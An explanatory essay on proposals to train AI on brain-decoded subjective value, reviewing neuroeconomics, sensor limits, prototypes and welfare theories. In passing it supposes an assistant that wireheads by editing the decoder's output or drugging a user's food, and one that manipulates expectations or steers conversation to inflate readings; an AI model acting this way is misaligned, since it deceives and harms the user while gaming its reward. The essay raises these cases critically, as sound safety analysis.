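# Could brain-measured subjective value serve as a safe target for AI optimization?

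## The proposal and the brain measurements behind it

A value signal is brain activity that rises and falls with subjective value, which is how much an option is worth to a particular person at a particular time. Neuroscientists have recorded such signals since the mid-2000s, mostly while volunteers chose between snacks, gambles or sums of money. Researchers in this field, called neuroeconomics, take from economics the idea that people choose by comparing values, and they look for signs of that comparison in the brain.

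Some researchers now want to use these recordings to train AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, describes the general idea, which is to infer the brain's reward functions from behavior and neural data, build the acceptable ones into AI systems, and leave out drives such as aggression and power-seeking.

An assistant built on this plan might choose a person's meals and films and decide which messages reach them and when. Its only aim would be to raise a number decoded from that person's brain. If the number rose month after month, would the assistant be serving the person?

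### Where a brain signal would enter AI training

Developers commonly finish training chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People either pick the better of two answers to the same request or rate each answer. Nobody can rate every answer a system might produce, so the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict human approval. They then adjust the AI system so that its answers score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behavior. The system therefore maximizes predicted approval, and the predictions are based on a limited sample of human judgments.

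Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes adding a brain term, under the name "reinforcement learning from human brain". The people who rate the answers would wear a headset or lie in a scanner as they did so, and training would push up the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the request, y is the answer, and r is the reward model's score. B is a number derived from valuation-related brain activity, and α sets its weight. The last term is the penalty, weighted by β. In it, π is the probability that the system gives answer y, and π_ref is the same probability under a reference version of the system. When α is zero, the formula is ordinary RLHF. Donoso keeps r and describes brain data as a complement to ratings. At the opposite extreme, the meal-choosing assistant drops r and tries to raise only B.

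Donoso allows B to be a model's prediction of the brain response instead of a live recording, because training uses vast numbers of answers that nobody in a scanner has seen.

### From a dinner to the assistant's next choice

The chain from the user's evening to the assistant's behavior has seven parts: the experience, brain activity, a sensor, a decoder, a reading, a reward model and the AI's choice. A single dinner can illustrate the six links between them.

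1. The user tastes a lentil curry, and neurons in several regions change their firing. The change may reflect something other than the worth of the curry: Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found that one region tracked the value of an offer at first and, once people committed to a choice, their confidence in it.
2. A sensor picks up a physical trace of the activity, either electrical or in the blood supply. The trace can miss deep regions altogether, or mix in muscle activity and head movement.
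3. The recording goes to a decoder, a statistical model that turns recorded brain activity into an estimate of subjective value or a predicted choice. Engineers fit it to past examples with known answers, such as dinners the user has already bid on, and any fault in those answers passes into the decoder.
4. The decoder gives out a number, say 7.2 for the curry, and this number is the reading. It can shift while the curry stays the same: Mattoni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response*, scanned four people over 44 sessions and found that brain responses to reward had very low test-retest reliability and moved with mood and alertness.
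5. The user cannot eat every dinner in town, so a reward model learns to predict the reading from a description of the dish. For dishes unlike any in the recordings the prediction may be badly off, with no recording to check it against.
6. The assistant orders whatever has the highest predicted reading. A thorough search for high numbers also turns up the dishes whose numbers are too high by mistake.

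Wireheading, an extreme form of the sixth link, means raising a reward signal by acting on the signal or its source instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track. An assistant would be wireheading if it edited the decoder's output file, or if it slipped a stimulant into the curry because the drug raised the recorded activity.

Perfect engineering at every link would still leave a gap between what a person chooses and what is good for them. In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) treats brain recordings as noisy evidence about quantities in a model of how a person chooses, and argues that no recording can settle which of those choices are good for the person.

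### How experimenters put a number on subjective value

Experimenters can't directly observe what a snack is worth to someone, so they infer it from behavior. Rangel and Clithero's 2014 handbook chapter, *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice*, describes the usual procedures. In the simplest, people rate how much they would like to have the item at the end of the experiment.

Bids are a stricter measure because money is at stake. In a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, the volunteer names the most they would pay for a chocolate bar, say $3. A computer then draws a random price. If it draws $2, the volunteer buys the bar for $2; if it draws $4, they don't buy it. Because the bid affects whether they buy but not the price, volunteers do best by bidding what the bar is worth to them. Someone who bids $5 for a bar worth $3 to them may have to pay $4, and someone who bids $1 may miss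 the chance to buy it for $2.

Experimenters can also work backwards from choices, usually with a logistic model:

P(curry over pizza) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(V_curry − V_pizza)))

V is subjective value, and k is how strongly the person's choices depend on it. If the two dishes have equal value, the person has a 50% chance of picking either. If k is 1 and the curry's value is 2 higher, the person picks the curry about 88% of the time. Given enough choices, the experimenter can find the values that best reproduce them.

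Researchers measure value from bids or choices before anyone looks at the brain. They then count a region as carrying a value signal if its activity follows those bids or choices (Rangel and Clithero describe many further controls). But this measure of value shifts a little. Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, ran a snack auction with 20 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The snacks came in random order, yet the patients as a group tended to bid more right after a high bid, as did most of a comparison group of 35 healthy people. A decoder trained on such bids would learn this tendency along with the values.

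### The regions involved

In a 2007 experiment by Plassmann and colleagues, which Rangel and Clithero describe, hungry volunteers in a scanner bid on snacks shown in pictures. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobe, rose with the bids, as did activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and to the side. Later experiments found that vmPFC activity also tracked the value of money, trinkets and unpleasant foods.

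The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies above the eyes, next to the vmPFC and partly overlapping it. The boundary is loose enough that some papers use the two names for the same region (Stott and Redish, 2015, *Representations of Value in the Brain*). In monkeys, single OFC neurons change their firing rate with the subjective value of the reward on offer. Shih and colleagues also found value signals in human OFC, but only about 30% of recording sites across the areas they examined carried one, and those sites were scattered rather than clustered.

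The nucleus accumbens is a small structure deep in the brain, part of the ventral striatum. It is active when a person anticipates a reward, and it receives a dense supply of the chemical messenger dopamine. Researchers disagree about whether all this activity amounts to a common currency, a single scale on which the brain compares unlike goods.

### Reward, expected value, prediction error and pleasure

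"Reward signal" can refer to any of four quantities, and an assistant would behave differently depending on which one its decoder picked up.

Reward is the outcome a person receives, such as the curry, or the number r that represents it in a model. Expected value is the average reward a person can anticipate. If the kitchen produces a dinner worth 10 on seven nights out of ten and one worth nothing on the others, the expected value is 7. Reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward they expected. Pleasure is how it feels to eat the curry.

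The prediction error has a standard formula, which Zhu sets out:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) is the value the person expected from the situation they were in, r_t is the reward that came, and V(s_{t+1}) is the value they now expect from what comes next. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. If nothing of interest follows the dinner, the formula shrinks to reward minus expectation:

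- Expected 6, received 10: δ = 10 − 6 = +4
- Expected 10, received 10: δ = 10 − 10 = 0
- Expected 10, received 6: δ = 6 − 10 = −4

The same excellent dinner scores +4 or 0, depending on what the user expected. An assistant that maximized prediction errors would therefore gain by keeping expectations low, such as by calling every restaurant mediocre. Bad news itself produces a negative error, so the assistant would have to lower expectations while the headset was off. If it maximized expected value instead, it could score well by showing the user enticing menus, even if the food was mediocre.

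Dopamine neurons are the best-known carriers of prediction errors. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the classic recordings from macaques, in which 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more for an unexpected reward, did not respond to a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The pattern is clearest in the neurons that run to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. Even in the accumbens, though, dopamine release also ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Researchers still disagree about whether those ramps reflect value, motivation or some version of the prediction error.

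In people, expected value and prediction error usually rise together, because seeing a good option is a pleasant surprise. Hare and colleagues separated the two in 2008 by showing volunteers a food, its price and the result of an unrelated lottery all at once. The lottery changed the prediction error without changing what the food was worth. Activity in the vmPFC tracked the food's value, while activity in the ventral striatum tracked the prediction error. Rangel and Clithero, who report the experiment, add that some other studies find value signals in the ventral striatum but many do not, an inconsistency they call puzzling.

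Pleasure is harder to separate from value. An attractive face can produce a pleasant response even when there is nothing to choose, and Rangel and Clithero treat such responses as a confound because they correlate with value but are distinct from it. They suggest adding trials in which volunteers see the same items but make no choice. The pleasant response should persist in those trials, while the value signal should disappear. This control seems imperfect, because the same chapter cites experiments in which vmPFC activity followed value while people merely looked at things. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* summarizes literature showing that activity there also scales with pleasantness ratings, willingness to pay, anticipated reward and expected value. The location of a signal therefore does not show which of these quantities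 it represents. Wanting (the drive to get something) and liking (the pleasure of having it) also depend on partly separate brain systems.

### What the sensors can record

Four kinds of sensor matter for the proposal. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measure blood oxygen, which changes a few seconds after neural activity changes. Electroencephalography (EEG) and implanted electrodes measure the electrical activity itself. Most of the figures below come from *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*, a review by Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues (2026). The 1 to 3 cm range for fNIRS comes from *Applications and advances of combined fMRI-fNIRs techniques in brain functional research*.

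| Method | What it records | Detail in space | Detail in time | Practical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygen throughout the brain | A few millimeters | Seconds | The person lies still inside a large, costly magnet |
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Coarse; deep sources are hard to locate | Milliseconds | Movement and electrical interference |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen in the outer cortex, from near-infrared light | 1 to 3 cm; weak beyond about 2 cm under the skull | 2 to 10 samples a second, of a response that takes seconds | No access to deep structures |
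| Implanted electrodes | Voltages on or inside the brain | Down to single neurons | Milliseconds | Surgery; coverage only where the electrodes sit |

fMRI covers more of the brain than the other methods. Mattoni and colleagues recorded activity in blocks 2.7 mm across, about every 1.6 seconds. But Frisby, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising 7T‐fMRI for Imaging Regions of Magnetic Susceptibility*, describe the signal as particularly poor in orbitofrontal regions, which are among the most important here. The OFC sits close to air-filled cavities around the nose, which distort the magnetic field, and stronger magnets make the problem worse.

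Implanted electrodes avoid that trouble, and their signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times that of scalp EEG, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians. But they require an operation, and surgeons implant them only in patients with a medical need, such as epilepsy that drugs do not control. Phillips and colleagues cite a pooled complication rate of 0.9 to 1.7% for depth electrodes, though one recent large series had no complications.

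A home device would have to use EEG or fNIRS, and neither records these regions well. Light from an fNIRS headset does not reach the nucleus accumbens. With EEG, researchers can only infer vmPFC activity, because many different patterns of activity inside the head would produce the same voltages on the scalp. The inference sometimes works. Rangel and Clithero cite an EEG study that traced value-related activity to roughly the right part of the vmPFC, about 400 milliseconds into a decision.

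Two teams have nonetheless run much of the chain with wearable sensors. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had ten people wear a 64-channel EEG cap while they looked at AI-generated images and marked each one satisfactory or not. The best decoder predicted their verdicts correctly about 81% of the time, on a balanced set that excluded every trial where the person's two ratings disagreed. When the decoder's reading falls below 0.5, a language model rewrites the prompt and the image generator tries again. The readings guide the AI's output but are not used to update its parameters.

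Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, did train a robot on the signal. They recorded brain activity from 21 people who watched or steered a simulated robot arm as it picked up a cube, and a decoder estimated from each recording how good the robot's move had been. The decoder learned from the ratings of a near-optimal control program, so the team had to assume that the person watching would have agreed with them. The robot learned faster when the decoded signal adjusted the algorithm's running estimates of how good each action was. Those gains shrank when the researchers added noise to the decoder, which suggests that the brain data contributed to them. Adding the signal to the robot's reward, as Donoso's formula does, made little or no difference. This was one small simulation of a task that already had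 a well-defined reward, and the result may not carry over to a chatbot or a choice of dinner.

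## The case for aiming AI at the brain's value signal

People who want to use brain data in AI training start from the weaknesses of the alternatives. Developers can ask someone what they value or infer it from what they do, but both methods have well-known flaws.

Asking people what they want is easy, but their answers can be unreliable. A diner who loses nothing by a wrong answer can say they would order the salad, and many people give whichever answer makes them look good. Raters also get tired. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* that richer kinds of feedback take more mental effort, which can make the feedback shallow. Some people can barely answer at all. Zhang and colleagues designed their EEG image system for users with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which can take away speech and movement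 while leaving clear preferences intact.

Inferring preferences from what people do avoids the polite answers they give when asked, but it is hard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticizes human preferences as a target for AI, notes that even supporters of that target admit this difficulty. Someone who orders pizza four nights running may love pizza, be short of money, or not know about the curry house. They may never have been offered the choice that would show which explanation is right.

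A brain response might reveal a person's preference without asking them a question or having them make a choice. Experimenters have recorded brain activity while people merely looked at snacks, and have had some success predicting their snack choices from it. Donoso adds that some valuation processes run automatically, so a rater would have less opportunity to deliberately distort the result.

Donoso also argues more generally that because every voluntary action starts in the brain, brain activity must contain whatever produced the action, along with much that the action never shows, such as hesitation, effort and rejected alternatives. If a rater gives two answers four stars each, one immediately and the other after a long struggle, the brain recordings might differ even though the ratings are identical.

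A brain almost certainly holds more information than a star rating, but it's unclear whether today's sensors pick up the useful part. A decoder trained on ratings also learns to reproduce those ratings, including any politeness in them, so its agreement with them can't show that it is any better than they are.

### Using brain readings to make honesty pay

One experiment avoided the circularity because the experimenters assigned the values. In *Using neural measures of economic value to solve the public goods free-rider problem*, Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) studied a setting where people have a clear motive to misreport how much they value something.

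A public good is something that everyone can use once it exists, such as a street lamp. If each household pays according to what it says the lamp is worth, each has a reason to understate that value. If payments ignore the reports, a household with no use for the lamp may pay more than the lamp is worth to it. Economists have proved that a group that doesn't know how much its members value a public good cannot, in general, both make the best collective decision and guarantee that no one ends up worse off.

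Krajbich and colleagues gave the group a second source of information. Volunteers in an fMRI scanner learned how much money an abstract good would be worth to them, and a classifier estimated from their brain activity whether that value was high or low. Their payment depended on both the value they reported and the classifier's estimate. The classifier was right only somewhat more often than chance, yet the volunteers mostly told the truth.

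A simplified version of the arithmetic shows why a poor classifier can be enough. Suppose that a lie saves someone $3, that the classifier is right 60% of the time, and that anyone whose report disagrees with it pays a $20 fine. An honest person pays the fine 40% of the time, for an average of $8. A liar pays it 60% of the time, for an average of $12. Lying saves $3 and costs an extra $4, so honesty pays. The group can hand everyone a flat $8 to make up for the fines that honest people incur by bad luck. In general, if p is the classifier's accuracy and g is the gain from lying, the fine F has to satisfy:

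F > g / (2p − 1)

As p falls toward 0.5, the required fine grows without limit, and at 0.5 no fine works. The calculation also assumes that people care only about their average payoff. Someone who fears a large fine through bad luck may refuse to take part.

This is probably the best evidence that a brain reading can add something to what people say. But the reading served only as a check on a report, and nobody tried to increase it. The value it tracked was also a sum of money that the experimenters had just announced, which is much simpler than what a curry is worth to someone on a given day.

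### Reinforcement learning from human brain

Donoso, who works at the company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, would record several signals from the raters and use each one differently.

| Signal | Regions Donoso links to it | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and value | Ventral striatum, vmPFC, OFC | Add to the reward model's score |
| Confidence | vmPFC | Give more weight to ratings that people were sure of |
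| Novelty and salience | Ventral striatum, amygdala | Send surprising answers for closer evaluation |
| Negative emotion | Amygdala, insula | Penalize the answer |

The reward model could also learn to predict both the brain signals and the ratings, which might make it more robust. All these versions still use the ratings. Donoso argues that EEG would add little to the cost of a rating session, since the raters are already present and paying them is already expensive.

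The plan is milder than the assistant that relies on one user's brain readings, because the developer records only raters' brains and stops before releasing the model. But Donoso also imagines a later stage in which a system adapts its answers to the user's own signs of stress, curiosity or fatigue, which is much closer to that assistant.

The table lists the vmPFC for both value and confidence, which creates a problem. A rater who is certain that an answer is terrible should produce a low value signal and a high confidence signal in the same region. If the decoder can't separate the two, training could reward the terrible answer. Donoso acknowledges the general problem that activity in a region does not straightforwardly identify the mental process behind it, and that recordings are noisy and differ from person to person. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiment. It leaves open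 how many recordings the method would need.

### What the prototypes measured

Several teams have built parts of such a system. Most of them recorded something other than subjective value.

In a 2025 fNIRS study, Santaniello and colleagues recruited 25 people and excluded two from the analysis. Participants wore a headband that recorded from the prefrontal cortex while they watched or steered a program in three simulated tasks: moving a cube with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft, and playing the game Flappy Bird. In the watching condition, the program performed well until the researchers made it fail at a random moment. The researchers then tested whether classifiers could predict from a few seconds of brain data how well the task was going.

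The team scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged failures that were real with the share of real failures that the classifier flagged. The average was 67% for telling good play from bad (chance was 50%) and 46% for telling apart three levels of play (chance was 33%). *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier short version, reported higher scores of about 77% and 72%.

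The main obstacle was applying a classifier to new people. When the team tested one on someone whose data it had not learned from, the two-way score fell to between 44% and 54%, depending on the task, which is roughly chance. Adding a fifth of the new person's data raised it to between 52% and 57%. A home assistant would apparently need a long calibration for every user.

The labels in this study measured how far play departed from near-optimal. Nobody asked the participants how much they cared about the outcome, and some called the watching tasks "boring". The short version says the method uses the "intrinsic human reward system", but fNIRS cannot measure activity in the deep structures at the center of that system. A sudden crash on the screen could change prefrontal blood flow through surprise, attention or frustration. The signal the classifiers detected is best described as a response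 to good and bad performance, which is closer to error detection than to subjective value.

The driving prototype went further, because its brain-based term trained a controller. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 32 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator and analyzed EEG from 20 of them. The others had motion sickness or did not engage enough with the task. When a car ahead braked without warning, the researchers looked for the P3, a positive voltage peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event. They then trained a small network to predict from the view of the road whether a scene would produce a strong P3, so drivers no longer had to wear an EEG cap. The network was right 82% of the time.

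The prediction entered the controller's reward with a weight of −1, next to a penalty of 100 for a collision, a small penalty for standing still, and a term for keeping a sensible distance. The driving score, which has a maximum of 100, combines the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions:

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 16 | 45 |
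| RLHF, with 2,000 comparisons by three people | 66 | 49 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 | 57 |

These results are averages of five training runs, which varied widely. In the braking task, the spread was 31 points for the brain-based method and 39 for RLHF, so the brain-based method's 13-point lead may be due to chance.

Zhuang and colleagues read the P3 as a sign of mental effort or difficulty. It was larger when drivers had to brake than when an automatic system did it for them, which fits that reading. But a P3 also follows surprises unrelated to the task, and the voltage peak doesn't show whether the event was bad. The engineers made that judgment when they chose the minus sign. It is also unclear how much the EEG contributed, because no comparison system used a hazard detector built without brain data, and a network that had learned to spot a braking car might have done just as well.

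Three EEG projects come closer to preferences. Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, used existing recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from movie reviews. Their decoder's task was to give the more positive sentence in each pair the higher score. It was right 79.3% of the time from the text alone, 82.9% with the EEG added, and 75.4% with random noise in place of the EEG. A language model trained on the decoder's rankings then wrote positive reviews about as well as one trained on human labels. So the EEG did carry information about the reviewer's opinion of the film, but that doesn't show how much the reader enjoyed the review, since people can enjoy reading a negative one.

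*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* is close to a direct test of whether brain data can supplement a reward model. In it, 21 people judged pairs of answers from models that handle both images and text. Combining their EEG with existing reward models did not beat the reward models alone, although real EEG did better than noise.

The system that Zhang and colleagues built is the most plausible measure of subjective value, because its decoder was trained on each person's own judgments of images. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that users found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92% after EEG-guided retries. However, the study compared these retries with the first image, not with retries that ignored the EEG, and retrying a failed image often improves it even without EEG guidance. Many of the prompts also tested accuracy, such as one that called for seven ice cubes and three coins. A participant who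 was "unsatisfied" with six ice cubes may only have noticed a mistake.

### Would a high-reward life be a good one?

Better sensors could fix many of these faults, but they would not show that increasing the measured quantity makes a life better. The philosopher Patrick Butlin discussed that problem in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021) for a related target, the human reward function.

Butlin points out that the phrase "what people value" is ambiguous. It could mean what people choose, what they desire, what they believe is good, how their brains represent the worth of actions and outcomes, or their underlying dispositions to find some stimuli rewarding or pleasant. An AI system could learn any of these. Butlin's test for a target is whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. To apply the test without first settling what a good life is, Butlin borrows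 a list of goods from philosophers: pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement, the growth of abilities, and excellence in work and play.

A reward function, in this sense, is a person's innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as positive, and injury and illness as negative. The reward function does not include ice cream, books, sports or particular friends, because people have to learn to value those. It is appealing as a target because it seems more fundamental than anything learned. A baseball fan who had grown up in another country might love cricket instead, but either love would have developed from the same innate rewards.

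Butlin thinks a life that maximized such a function could be much better than one of endless eating. If people get high levels of social reward only from real friendships and family ties, a high-reward life would contain good relationships as well as plenty of food and little physical suffering, and happiness would presumably follow. The goods most likely to be missing are knowledge and achievement. Yet psychologists find that people explore, play and learn without any external reward, and some theorists explain part of this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. Someone who has mastered a puzzle can make no more progress on it, so they have to find a harder one. On this theory, a high-reward life would involve acquiring knowledge and developing abilities, and other innate rewards might bring in achievement and excellence.

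Much of this argument depends on an assumption. If an artificial companion could supply the same social cues as a friend, a person would not need the friend to have a high-reward life.

Butlin also gives three reasons for doubt:

- **Where reward comes from.** In standard reinforcement learning, reward reaches the agent from outside, like the score in a video game. Animals receive no such number. Their brains have to work out from sights and tastes how rewarding something is, and then generate the signal internally. The computer scientist Andrew Barto therefore compares the learning agent to a little person inside the mind, who receives signals from the rest of the brain. If that is the right picture, brain stimulation alone could produce a high-reward life.
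- **Pleasure.** If pleasure is the reward, any very pleasant life scores highly, including one spent inside a machine that simulates pleasant experiences. This does not follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several. The relationship is uncertain.
- **Whether people have a reward function.** Humans seem to learn values through several systems. If those systems use different reward functions, there is no single function for an AI to adopt. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how people learn and choose, in which case there may be no such function at all.

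Even if all three doubts were answered, a reward function would differ from a recorded value signal. The function is a rule that assigns worth to stimuli and does not change as the person learns, while the value signal is activity at a particular moment and reflects what the person has come to value. For example, ice cream is absent from the reward function, but it may produce a large response in the vmPFC of someone who loves it.

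The difference weakens the hopeful half of Butlin's argument as applied to brain recordings. Butlin's hope was that a person could get a lot of reward only by actually having friends and learning things, but a value signal can rise when someone sees a picture of a snack, before they have eaten anything. The worry about stimulation still applies fully, because the recorded signal is inside the brain by definition.

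### Preferences as the output of a critic

Some writers on AI alignment see a closer tie between learned values and innate reward. Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates train the actor. These writers hold that the human brain also has a critic, made up of the dopamine system and connected areas such as the amygdala, and that a person's preferences are its outputs.

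*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* gives a similar account. Over a lifetime, a person learns a value function that marks all sorts of things as good or bad, and this learning traces back to innate reward calculations centered on the hypothalamus and brainstem. If you keep asking a friend why they want something, they eventually name something that simply seems good to them.

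This idea appeals to anyone who hopes to aim AI at brain signals, because a good recording of the critic would be a recording of preference itself. In its boldest form, the idea extends to abstractions, so that valuing freedom means having a brain that releases dopamine at the thought of freedom. The evidence for that is indirect. Most of the precise experiments involve animals that learn, for instance, that a light comes a few seconds before food. Monkeys' dopamine neurons also respond when the animal is about to find out how much water it will get, even though finding out doesn't change the amount. This suggests that the system handles more than food and drink, but information about water is much less abstract than freedom.

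The standard objection uses heroin as its example. A dose would strongly excite the critic, yet most people who have never tried heroin do not want it, and it would be odd to insist that they secretly do. According to the objection, their refusal is stored in the actor, in habits and plans that years of experience have shaped. Someone who copied only the critic would miss that refusal and conclude that everybody wants heroin.

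Defenders of the view reply that a person can imagine what follows the dose. When the person pictures the withdrawal, the debts and the lost friends, the critic gives those outcomes very low values, so the total comes out against heroin. They add that the critic also trained the person's habits.

The reply explains reasonably well why people refuse heroin, but it creates a problem for using the critic as a target, because the critic's output now depends on which consequences the person has in mind. The same person would give a high reading while imagining the rush and a low one while imagining the month after it, so an assistant optimized for high readings could get them just by keeping the conversation on the rush.

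## The case that a value signal is not a measure of welfare

The heroin example is an extreme case of a simple argument:

1. A value signal tracks what drives a person's choices.
2. What drives a person's choices can differ from what is good for them.
3. Therefore, a higher reading need not mean a better life.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since researchers call brain activity a value signal only if it tracks people's bids or choices. Even if the conclusion is true, readings and welfare might still rise together most of the time, at least for people who mostly want things that are good for them. But an assistant that has only the readings can't detect when they diverge from welfare.

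Most of the disagreement is about premise 2. It is partly a factual disagreement about how often people's drives lead them away from what benefits them, and partly a philosophical one about what it means for something to benefit a person.

### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024) hold that dopamine drives wanting, while liking depends on other systems. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, and *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* describes the experiments that led Robinson and Berridge to a different view.

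Rats can't say what they enjoy, so researchers watch their faces. Like human infants, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Blocking dopamine didn't reduce the licking, as it should have if dopamine caused pleasure. Researchers then destroyed nearly all the dopamine supply to the nucleus accumbens and the rest of the striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips when sugar water entered their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food harder but didn't show more enjoyment of it.

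In one experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat came near a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but the stimulated rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. A decoder trained on what these rats pursued would assign a high value to electric shocks.

Evidence from humans also suggests that wanting and liking are separate. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower people's reported wanting of rewards but not their liking. Parkinson's patients, whose brains are short of dopamine, rate the taste of milkshakes as highly as other people do. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly may develop strong new urges, in some cases to gamble, shop or binge. People can want something without knowing it. In one study, cocaine users could press a button for saline or another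 for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Liking seems to depend more on the brain's own opioids. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave 21 men naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, on one day and a placebo on another. While being scanned, the men pressed a button quickly to earn money or a look at an erotic picture. Naloxone lowered their pleasure ratings of the most explicit pictures. It also weakened the response to those pictures in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and lateral OFC, but had no clear effect while the men waited to see them. These regions overlap with those that carry value signals, so a decoder aimed at them might detect wanting at one moment and liking a few seconds later.

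Robinson and Berridge use the distinction between wanting and liking to explain addiction. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a bar or a lighter. The change can last for years after the person stops. Wanting therefore grows while liking stays level or falls. One study followed drinkers for ten years and found that those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more but liked it about as much as before. An assistant that maximized a wanting signal in one of these drinkers could raise the signal by putting a bottle in view.

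This evidence has limits. A 2025 review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, treats the split as a departure from the norm. According to the review, wanting normally works by influencing how much a reward is worth to the person, and the exceptions often involve drugs or other artificial interference with dopamine. For an ordinary choice between curry and pizza, the two may agree well enough.

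The strength of this case also depends on which signal the assistant uses. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes the urge that a cue triggers from ordinary wanting, which has a goal the person could state. A smoker who is trying to quit can feel a strong urge for a cigarette and still bid nothing for a pack. Such urges arise mainly in the dopamine system, while researchers usually identify vmPFC value signals from bids and ratings. The rat experiments are therefore stronger evidence against using a reading from the nucleus accumbens. The case against a vmPFC reading has to rely more on ordinary mistakes, such as bidding on a dinner that will make you ill.

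### What three theories of welfare would accept

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. They would use a signal recorded while someone reads a menu only to forecast how much that person will enjoy the dinner. To measure welfare, they would accept a reading of liking taken throughout the dinner and, ideally, throughout the person's life.

Nobody can yet take a reading of pleasure from the brain. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the circuits that generate liking are small and fragile, while those for wanting are large and robust. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists several known "hotspots" where local stimulation can increase a rat's liking of sweetness, including small parts of the nucleus accumbens and the OFC. A headset would have little chance of isolating them. *Can they Feel* also distinguishes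 areas that cause pleasure from areas whose activity merely rises and falls with it. A hedonist could use either kind as a gauge, but an assistant that raised activity in the second kind might add no pleasure.

Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Even on this theory, which seems the most favorable to a value signal, the signal is not enough to measure welfare. It tracks how much people want things, but whether they get them depends on the world. A mother who wants her son to be safe gets what she wants only if he is safe, and her brain activity could be the same if he were in danger and someone had lied to her about it. A desire theorist could use brain readings to find out what she wants and how strongly, but would still need to find out whether her son is safe.

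The desire theory of welfare needs a rule about which desires count. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined giving someone an addictive drug that brings no pleasure, along with a free lifetime supply. Each morning the person has an intense desire for the drug and satisfies it at once. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, the addiction is a great benefit. Most desire theorists avoid this result by counting only desires that the person would keep after reflection and with good information, or desires about how their life as a whole should go. They would then have to discount the cue-driven urges that Robinson and Berridge describe, and a decoder can't discount those urges unless someone labels them first.

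On objective-list theories, things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. No brain reading could measure how well a life goes by such a list, because friendship also involves the other person. Pleasure is normally on the list too, so a reading of liking could cover one item. A defender of the value signal might answer that people want friends and knowledge, so raising the signal would also bring them the other items on the list. That depends on whether something easier to provide can produce the same signal, which was one of Butlin's doubts about reward.

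### The experience machine

Hedonism is the only one of these theories on which a good enough brain reading could in principle measure welfare completely. The best-known objection to hedonism therefore also applies to the most ambitious version of the proposal.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected most people to refuse a lifetime in the machine, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, including whether they actually write the novel.

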